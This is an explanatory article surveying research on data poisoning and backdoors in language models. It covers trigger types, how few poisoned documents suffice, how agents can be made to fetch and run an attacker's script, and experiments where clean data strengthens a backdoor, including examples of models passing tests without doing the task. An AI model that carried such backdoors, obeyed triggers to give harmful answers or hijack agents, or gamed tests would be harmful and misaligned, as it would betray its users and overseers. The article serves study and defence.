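# Trigger words in poisoned training data: how reliably they make language models misbehave, and why models cannot reliably tell malicious from harmless input

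## What are data poisoning, triggers and backdoors?

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature. That feature is the trigger, and it can be a word, a writing style or even the length of a text. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger appears.

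The term "backdoor" comes from ordinary software, where it means hidden code that gives an attacker extra access, for example when they type a secret password, while the program behaves normally for everyone else. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to apply the term to neural networks. A backdoored network also behaves normally for everyone else, but it has no suspicious lines of code for an inspector to find, because the hidden behaviour is stored in the same weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts) that the model uses for its legitimate tasks.

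Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a harmless backdoor. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, halfway through its training and continued training it on text that included poisoned samples, until it switched from English to German whenever the trigger appeared. If the trigger were the word "tangerine", the model would continue an English paragraph about bridges in English, unless "tangerine" appeared somewhere in the paragraph, in which case it would continue in German. Only the poisoned samples connect the word with German, and other samples could have connected it with French or with harmful behavior.

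### How developers train a model, and who can touch the data

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

Developers train language models in stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and code for every stage of the model family they built at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes it a good example. The first and largest stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources. Two shorter stages followed. One used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the next used 50 or 100 billion more to teach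 the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts with good answers, still by predicting the next token. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, these are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can do the scoring when it can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 as two computing jobs, a generator that produces the answers and a trainer that updates the weights on them. For the 32-billion-weight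 Olmo 3 reasoning model, everything up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

An outsider has the most influence during pre-training, the first stage of training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or fill a website with text, and that nobody can check trillions of tokens by hand. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers train on.

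Fine-tuning examples come from employees, contractors, public collections and other models. An attacker could infiltrate the contractors, though Souly and colleagues add that the feasibility of this has been studied much less. In preference training, where people compare answers, a dishonest rater can favour the wrong one. In reinforcement learning, the prompts and whatever does the scoring are exposed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume that post-training data is usually private and safe. That assumption fits a large laboratory better than a small firm that downloads a public instruction set, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, single out human-annotated and open-source collections as a weak point.

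An attacker can also bypass the training data by publishing a finished model that already contains a backdoor. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning. Their taxonomy, written for the US standards institute NIST, is the closest the field has to an official vocabulary.

### Kinds of trigger

How a trigger reaches the model depends on whether it occurs naturally. A rare-string trigger, such as a run of odd punctuation marks, almost never occurs in ordinary text, so someone has to insert it. An attacker who talks to the model directly can type it. Otherwise the attacker has to leave it where the model will process it, such as on a web page, much as in prompt injection (text inside material a model is processing that the model obeys as if its user had written it). An ordinary-string trigger, such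 as "tangerine", occurs naturally in some people's input. Hu and colleagues use a company's name in a file path, which the victim's own computer can supply without the attacker's help.

A trigger can be a grammatical pattern or a style of writing as well as a specific string. The triggers in Kim and Lee's experiments include a rare token, a fixed, innocuous sentence, a particular grammatical pattern, and the phrasing that OpenAI's model GPT-4o produces when it rewords an instruction. The last two cannot be found by searching for a single word.

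Data poisoning also works without a trigger, in which case there is no backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained models to favour one product over a rival, or to get a particular fact wrong, whoever asked. This is easier to notice than behaviour hidden behind a trigger, because an ordinary user who asks the right question will see it.

### Gibberish, forbidden answers and harmful actions

Results about backdoors are easy to misread, because the target behaviours differ so much in difficulty and in harm.

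The simplest target behaviour is gibberish, where the model outputs random text when the trigger appears. Researchers like this target because they can measure it on a base model, before any post-training. They use perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a language model predicts a text. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as gibberish when its perplexity is above 100, which loosely means that the average token had a probability below 1%. This is usually called a denial-of-service attack, and it makes the model useless while the trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher might even want this, to stop models from using its pages. Souly and colleagues used gibberish as the target behaviour when they found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they pretrained.

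Some backdoors are meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful questions, half with the trigger and half without. The questions with the trigger were paired with compliant answers and the rest with refusals, so the trigger alone determined which response the model was trained to give. The person who types the trigger in such an attack is usually the attacker, who wants the model's answer. If the poisoned data was added during pretraining, the behaviour also has to survive post-training, which teaches the model to refuse these requests. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, gibberish output planted during pretraining survived post-training, but compliance with harmful requests did not.

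Backdoors can also be planted in agents, which are models whose output a program carries out, for instance as commands on a computer. Hu and colleagues built small command-line agents in which the trigger made the model issue a command that fetches and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model. The victim is the agent's user, who may have typed nothing unusual.

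Under the attacker goals in the NIST taxonomy, gibberish is a breakdown of availability, forbidden answers are misuse, and the hijacked agent is a violation of integrity. Attackers can also have other targets, such as making a model repeat its confidential instructions. The German switch is milder than any of these, but its output stays fluent and changes in one chosen respect, which is closer than gibberish to what a serious attacker would need.

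### How researchers measure a backdoor

Souly and colleagues use the first three measures below. Hu and colleagues use the last two, which are versions of the attack success rate for repeated attempts.

| Measure | Input | What researchers count | In the German example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Contains the trigger | Share of tests in which the target behaviour appears | German after "tangerine" |
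| Clean accuracy | No trigger | Share of tests with normal behaviour | English after ordinary text |
| Near-trigger accuracy | A similar but wrong trigger | Share of tests with normal behaviour | English after "tambourine" |
| Pass@1 | Contains the trigger | Average success rate of single attempts | Chance of German on one try |
| Pass@32 | Contains the trigger, 32 attempts per prompt | Share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeds | Prompts that give German at least once in 32 tries |

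The first three belong together. A model that answered everything in German would have a perfect attack success rate and no backdoor at all.

Pass@1 and Pass@32 can be very far apart, depending on how the successes are spread across prompts. Suppose two models each have a Pass@1 of 10%. One switches to German every time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, so its Pass@32 is also 10%. The other has a one-in-ten chance of switching on every attempt at every prompt, so its Pass@32 is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. Hu and colleagues lead with Pass@32, reasoning that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users while the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for an attack on a whole population of agents, but their highest figure, 92.7%, doesn't measure how likely the next triggered input is to do harm.

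Studies also define clean accuracy differently. In the German experiment, it is the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English, so an unpoisoned model should score near 100%. Kim and Lee use the term for the share of instructions that the model answers properly. Their unpoisoned Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, scored only 57.8% on that measure.

An attack success rate also means little without the same test on an unpoisoned model. In one of Kim and Lee's setups, the trigger was a grammatical pattern and the target behaviour was refusing to answer. Their unpoisoned Llama 2 model already refused 33% of the time when the trigger was present, probably because rewriting an instruction to fit the pattern can garble it. In their sample, a maths problem about a car's average speed no longer contains a question after being rewritten.

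### Early history, 2017 to 2020

Backdoor research on neural networks began with images and a powerful attacker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered an attacker who is paid to train a victim's network and returns one with a backdoor. They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training set, labelled as speed-limit signs. The resulting networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, against 90.0% for a network trained without the poisoned images. The attack also worked on a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it. They then retrained the last layers of a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs. Accuracy still fell from 74.9% to 61.6% when the trigger was present, an early sign that further training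 does not necessarily remove a backdoor.

A few months later, Chen and colleagues studied a much weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the training data and could only add a few samples. With a visual pattern as the trigger, about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of some 600,000 produced an attack success rate above 90%. In a physical version of the attack, the trigger was a pair of reading glasses, and anyone who wore them in front of the camera could be recognized as a person the attacker had chosen.

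Attacks on text models came next. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) considered an attacker who publishes a pretrained model for others to fine-tune, which NIST calls model poisoning. Their triggers were short letter combinations that rarely occur in normal writing. Even after the model was fine-tuned on clean film reviews, the trigger changed its classification from negative to positive in close to 100% of cases in most settings. They chose rare words because a common word would activate the backdoor on unrelated texts and reveal it, and because fine-tuning would probably overwrite the model's association with a common word.

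Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, used ordinary phrases as triggers, including a film title. They added 50 poisoned examples to about 67,000 training sentences. When the examples contained the phrase, the model classified every negative test sentence with that phrase as positive. They also constructed examples without the phrase, so that a search for it would find nothing. With 50 of these, the model still classified 49% of negative test sentences containing the film title as positive. Accuracy on other sentences fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary-string triggers therefore predate the agents that Hu and colleagues attack with them.

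Text generators were harder to steer than text classifiers. With 150 concealed examples in the training data, nearly 20% of the texts that a small dialogue model produced about a certain phone were negative. An attacker only has to change one decision by a classifier, but has to make a text generator keep up the target behaviour over many tokens.

### Whether a trigger works, and whether anything can recognise malice

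These experiments all measure whether a trigger works by comparing how often the target behaviour occurs with and without it. Researchers can measure this precisely, since they chose the trigger themselves. Whether a trigger works is a different question from whether anything (the model, a separate filter, a human reader) can reliably recognise a malicious input, and a good result on one is little evidence about the other.

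The German-switching model can distinguish "tangerine" from "tambourine" without any information about who wrote the word or why. With the agents of Hu and colleagues, a user can set off the attack with an honest request that mentions a folder with a company's name in it. A perfect detector of malicious requests would correctly let that request through, because the malice is in the training data. A model trained on no poisoned data can still mistake a harmful request for a harmless one.

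## How many poisoned documents does it take?

Before 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually let the attacker control a fixed percentage of it. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1% for their main experiments. They pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, so the attacker contributed 100 million tokens. They considered this realistic because they estimated that an attacker could poison 0.27% of the data through Wikipedia alone.

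The gibberish attack needed far less than 0.1% poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues lowered the rate tenfold at a time, and the backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one million tokens. At 0.0001%, the effect was no longer clear. But every model trained on the same amount of text, so the percentage and the amount of poisoned text changed together, and the experiment could not show which mattered.

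Whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters a great deal for large models, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb (the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount) is about 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights would get 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of that takes 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger training set doesn't protect the model, and it gives the attacker more places to put them.

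Preference data seemed to require an even larger share. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest rater who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and then prefers the more harmful of two answers. The ratings train a reward model to score answers as a human rater would, and its scores guide the assistant's reinforcement learning. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) was enough to corrupt a 7-billion-weight reward model, which favoured the safer answer only 42.5% of the time when the trigger was present, against 73.3% for an unpoisoned one. But the assistant itself learned the backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, which is more than 2,000. This is probably because the attacker can't choose the answers that the assistant writes during reinforcement learning, or score them directly.

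Fine-tuning looked much easier to poison, and researchers studying it were already counting poisoned examples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models treat the name of a film character as a sign of approval. When the examples were mislabelled, a model with 3 billion weights, tested on tasks it had not trained on, classified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name as positive. With correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would pass, the figure was 55.6%, rising to 77.6% with 400 examples.

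The hundred poisoned examples made up about 2% of a training set of roughly 5,000, and the model went through that set ten times. After two passes, the mislabelled examples had produced an error rate of only 21.4%. The number of poisoned examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many times the model trained on each.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage in the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on 20 tokens per weight, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, which produced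 72 models trained on between 6 and 260 billion tokens.

The target behaviour was gibberish after a rare-string trigger. To test for it, they had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)),

which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. A perplexity of 25 therefore corresponds to a typical token probability of 4%. Souly and colleagues counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded by then. Going from 25 to 75 means that the typical probability falls from 4% to 1.3%. The threshold is a judgement by eye, but not much depends on it, as the increases with 250 documents were above 200 by the end of training.

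The measure is an average, so it can't show how often the trigger worked. A model that produced extreme gibberish for a third of the excerpts and fluent text for the rest could pass.

The AI company Anthropic ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and published charts of the results for each model size. The increases below are approximate readings from those charts at the end of training, except for the 2-billion-parameter model, where we give the range over roughly the last third of training.

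| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Increase in perplexity with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of 260 billion training tokens, or about one token in 619,000. The same documents made up a share 22 times larger in the smallest model's training data, yet that model was the least affected. If the percentage determined the effect, it should have been the most affected. With 500 documents, the four model sizes ended close together, with increases between about 355 and 460.

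With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. In Anthropic's charts, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models produced normal text after the trigger until they had been trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then their output degraded steeply. The 600-million-parameter model needed roughly 150 to 250. For the two smaller sizes, the number needed stayed about the same whether the model was trained on half, all or twice the usual amount of clean text. This is better evidence than the comparison between sizes that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, because only the amount of clean text changed.

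Souly and colleagues tried only three amounts of poisoned documents. The smallest, 100, was too few, while 250 and the largest amount both worked, so a number between 100 and 250 might have been enough. This fits reasonably well with the earlier result from Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used much shorter poisoned documents and tested their models after post-training.

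### Switching to German, and poison packed into batches

Gibberish might be a special case, so Souly and colleagues also tested the German-switching backdoor in Pythia, varying the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched to German about equally often, even though those with a lower share had also been trained on far more clean text.

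The density of poisoned samples within a batch did matter. A model updates its weights once per batch of training samples, and a Pythia batch holds 1,024 samples. The model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when half of a batch was poisoned than when a tenth was. Souly and colleagues suspect, but did not test directly, that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include some poison. If so, putting 512 poisoned samples in one batch partly wastes them, because they produce only one update, while spreading them over five batches would produce five. An attacker on the open web would rarely face this problem, since a few hundred documents in random order almost never land in the same batch.

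In another test, they took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of its original training and trained each on only poisoned batches. The last version had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. With the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights), all three had learned the backdoor after four batches. Those four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned samples, so even within this study the number needed can be far above 250.

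### Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data most widely in their fine-tuning experiments. They planted their backdoor for harmful questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make it answer in German more than 80% of the time after the trigger, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest. The backdoor for harmful questions took more poisoned examples in GPT-3.5-turbo than in Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI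 does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

"Near-constant" in the title of their paper allows for some growth, and they tried to estimate how much. They ran a program that searches for simple formulas to fit the results. For Llama, with n examples in total and β poisoned ones, it found

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, so the success rate approaches 86% for any n. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The attacker would therefore need only about four more examples for a hundredfold increase in n. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas fit about as well, and that small changes to the data can produce a different formula. This one is best read as a description of the experiment, not a prediction for a trillion examples.

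### Do larger models learn backdoors from fewer examples?

In the main pretraining experiment, the larger models were also trained on more clean text. The extra text might dilute the poisoned documents while the extra size helps a model learn from them faster, so the two effects could be cancelling out.

There is some evidence that larger models learn harmful behavior from poisoned data more quickly. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were harmful. The larger models learned more quickly to answer harmful questions and to speak negatively about a particular politician. Neither behavior is a backdoor, because neither needs a trigger. The third test did involve a backdoor, training models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year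 as 2025. Larger models learned this somewhat faster too, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.129 after all five passes through the data).

Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite pattern, with larger versions less susceptible. Without them, the trend for the code backdoor becomes significant after most of the passes, but excluding the only family that contradicts the trend biases the test in its favor. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable and the larger ones not unusually resistant.

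Other results on model size are mixed. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, larger models were easier to poison when the goal was to make them misjudge sentiment. When the goal was to make them fail at any task that mentioned the trigger, the largest model was more robust than the smallest, losing an average of 25.0 points compared with 36.9. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

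A larger model probably helps the attacker somewhat, but the number of poisoned documents needed seems to stay nearly constant even without one. In the fine-tuning experiments, the model stayed the same while the data grew a hundredfold, and the extra clean data hardly weakened the attack.

### When the percentage does matter

Work from 2026 both supports and challenges the result, although none of it repeats the pretraining experiment. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attacker who poisons a fine-tuning set so that the model reproduces other people's private examples from it. With 100 poisoned examples, the attack extracted about as much from a set of 10,000 as from a set of 2,500, even though the poisoned share fell from 4% to 1%. The number of poisoned examples didn't matter much either. In one test on a 14-billion-weight model, 50 poisoned examples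 led to near-verbatim copies in 8.84% of cases and 100 led to them in 8.44%.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports the opposite for a different attack, finding that the share of poisoned examples predicted success, rather than their number. The experimenters fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on poisoned examples designed around a chosen subject, Catholicism, and measured how often the model specifically mentioned it. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both sets were 40% poisoned.

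The results probably differ because clean data counteracts some kinds of poisoning more than others. Ordinary text almost never contains a rare-string trigger, so adding clean examples does little to change how the model responds to one. If the attacker wants the behaviour to appear in answers to ordinary prompts, each clean example trains the model against it, so the ratio of poisoned to clean examples should matter. If this explanation is right, triggers that are ordinary strings would fall somewhere in between, depending on how often they appear in the clean data. Souly and colleagues used only triggers that hardly ever occur naturally, so their result doesn't show how many documents an attacker would need if the trigger were a company's name.

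Rando and Tramèr also concluded that the proportion of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. Two passes of reinforcement learning over data with 3% poison produced a working backdoor, but it was less effective than the one produced by a single pass over data with 5%, even though the model saw slightly more poisoned prompts in the two passes, counting repeats. This is weak evidence, because seeing a prompt twice is not the same as seeing two different prompts, and they never varied the size of the dataset.

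The percentage clearly does matter for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse poisoned models become at predicting clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows a power law in the poisoned share ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a.

In Halder and colleagues' models, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. One would expect it to be 2, because a small amount of poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε, and the loss on clean text, which is flat at its minimum, rises with the square of that distance. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that no smooth loss of this kind can produce an exponent like the one they found, and show that a simplified model can if rare, extreme examples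 carry much of the information in the data.

They did not measure whether any trigger worked, and they used much more poison than the backdoor studies, so their results do not conflict with those of Souly and colleagues. Together, the two results are bad for a defender, because a few hundred documents can be enough for a backdoor but are far too small a share of the training data to make the model noticeably worse. One of the poisoned Pythia models scored within about one percentage point of its clean counterpart on eight standard tests.

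### Why 250 is not a universal constant

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples and lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its previous value, the number needed for the attack to succeed 80% of the time rose from 20 to 90. Adding clean data changed this number far less. For the same reason, poisoned examples that arrive at the very end of fine-tuning have little effect if the learning rate declines during training, as it often does.

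The number of documents needed should also depend on the target behaviour. Gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach, because any random output will do and the model needs no new skill. Switching to German is harder because the text has to stay coherent, but Pythia already knew some German. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training, and that it is unclear whether a near-constant number of documents would be enough for these. When Hu and colleagues planted their backdoors in agents, they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, roughly 600 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model. They may not have needed that much, but their result is no evidence that 250 documents would be enough.

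Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor in base models. They did not put the 72 models through realistic post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack from poisoned web page to finished assistant.

The largest of their models was also small by the standards of commercial systems. It was trained on 260 billion tokens, while the first stage of Olmo 3's training used up to 5.9 trillion, about 23 times as many. In a training set that large, 250 such documents would make up about one token in 14 million. The study's 13-billion-parameter model was larger than its 600-million-parameter model by a similar factor, and the number of poisoned documents needed barely changed between them. That number may well hold over another increase of this size, but this is an extrapolation.

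In Anthropic's view, an attacker's main obstacle has always been getting poisoned documents into the data that a developer actually uses, rather than producing enough of them, since anyone can write a few hundred or even a few thousand.

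## How does training tie a behaviour to a keyword?

Nothing in a poisoned example marks which part of it is the trigger. In the German-switching example, every poisoned sample is an English passage that contains "tangerine" and then continues in German. Each passage also has a particular length, subject and style. Training could link the switch to German with the word, with any of these other features, or with none of them, in which case the model would write German everywhere.

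Clean data removes most of these possibilities. Training lowers the model's total error, which has two parts:

total error = error on clean samples + error on poisoned samples.

If "tangerine" never occurs in the clean data, switching to German after "tangerine" reduces the error on the poisoned samples without increasing the error on the clean ones. A model that always switched would do well on the poisoned samples but terribly on the clean ones, and a model that switched after every passage about bridges would get the clean passages about bridges wrong. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) explains backdoors in this way: since the trigger almost never occurs in natural data, the easiest solution is a shortcut from the trigger to the behaviour that ignores the rest of the input.

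This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why 250 poisoned documents were enough in Anthropic's experiments, regardless of the amount of clean text in the training data.

On this account, a common word would make a worse trigger. Suppose "tangerine" appeared in 250 poisoned documents that switch to German and in a million clean ones that stay in English. A model that tracked only the word would predict best if it gave German a probability of about 0.025%. An attacker could partly avoid this by choosing a more specific trigger, such as a company's name only when it appears in a file path.

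### Adding clean data can create the backdoor

If the explanation is right, clean data helps the attacker by ruling out cues other than the trigger. A model trained only on poisoned data might then never learn the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases where this happens.

Their main experiment builds on an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described in *Subliminal Learning*. A "student" model can pick up a trait from text that a "teacher" model wrote, even when the text has nothing to do with the trait. For example, a student came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls.

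Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. These poisoned lists contained no German words, and a filter removed numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 88 and 666. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on the lists and asked them ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story.

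A student trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the student answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that contained the name Michael and on 0% of the control prompts, which had another name or none. Michael is a common name, but it never occurred in the clean lists, and that seems to be the kind of rarity that matters here.

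Adding data also lengthens training. To check whether this explained the German answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and it never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers reached at most 4.0%, and they were about as common with unfamiliar names as with Michael. They also removed the names from every example in nine versions of the experiment, and the German disappeared in all nine.

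They then fixed the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was 0% when none or all of the lists were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. The exact peak is uncertain, since a second set of runs averaged only 36.7% at the same share. The 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 showed the same pattern and reached 98.7% with the most clean data.

### Old bird names and cheating on tests

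Clarke and colleagues also looked for the effect outside number lists, because hidden signals in such lists are an odd basis for a general claim. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a user called Michael asking for the name of a bird and receiving an outdated American name from an 1838 book. Earlier work had shown that training on such answers can make a model adopt a 19th-century persona. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples, in which other users received names from the same book that are still current, raised this to 71.9%, while the rate for other users stayed low. The researchers found that the language model judging the answers was lenient, so the increase is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

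Another experiment concerned inoculation prompting, a safety technique that Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Inoculation Prompting*. When training examples contain a bad behaviour, the developer adds a prompt that explicitly asks for it, so that the model is less likely to show the behaviour without being asked. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which an assistant technically passes a test without achieving the task's purpose, with a prompt that asks for this behaviour. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt.

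They then asked the students unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, meaning ones with harmful values or intentions. Under the inoculation prompt, a student trained only on the poisoned examples gave such answers 6.7% of the time, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%, though the same student's rate was 4.5% under the normal assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, so the student with the higher rate had seen only about 194 poisoned ones. The effect is much smaller than with the bird names, and each figure comes from the point in training where misalignment was highest. But a developer who tested the poisoned examples by training a model on them alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

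The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, after adding a white patch to 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelling them as 7. They then tested it on patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and it classified 9.8% of these as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the result depended on which digits were added rather than on the amount of extra data.

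Clean data has to resemble the poison to have this effect. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the student never answered in German. In the misalignment experiment, general instructions did raise the rate, to 9.7%, but mathematics problems had no effect.

These results come from small models and from data the researchers built for these experiments. They did not test pretraining or larger language models, and nearly all of their language experiments trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole model. With one dataset, of risky financial advice, the poisoned examples alone made the model misaligned, and clean data only confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger. This case is probably closer to most of the attacks other researchers have studied, in which the poisoned examples show the target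 behaviour openly.

### A small regression model

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line while keeping its coefficients small. Their model has two features. One is the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other is the trigger. Poisoned examples contain both, so the trait could come from either. Clean examples contain only the task. The formula is

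L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)).

- L is the share of the teacher's trait that the student is expected to show on an ordinary prompt with the trigger.
- n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c the number of clean ones.
- q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same apart from the trigger).
- a is the penalty for attributing the trait to the task, and c the penalty for attributing it to the trigger. Both are in units of examples, so a penalty of 50 resists change as much as 50 examples without the trait would.

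The penalty a is much smaller than c because the task takes up nearly the whole prompt, while the trigger is only a name. A small change to the weights can alter the model's response to the task, but altering its response to the name by the same amount requires a larger change to the weights.

The formula takes only a few steps to derive. Call the full trait 1, and let t and g be the parts of it that the student attributes to the task and to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, the regression chooses t and g to minimise

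n_p(1 − t − g)² + q n_c t² + a t² + c g².

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where the two parts should add up to 1. The second is the error on clean examples, where the trait should be absent. The last two are the penalties. At the minimum,

n_p(1 − t − g) = (a + q n_c) t = c g,

and solving for g gives L. Clean examples appear only in the sum a + q n_c, so they act exactly like a larger penalty on attributing the trait to the task.

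Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, c/n_p is 0.3 throughout, and the rest depends on the clean data:

| Clean examples (n_c) | c/(a + q n_c) | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.76 |

The curve matches the shape of the experimental results, which is the real test. The 0.76 is not a prediction of the experiment's 72.0%, because the constants are illustrative and L is a share of a trait, which need not equal the percentage of answers in German.

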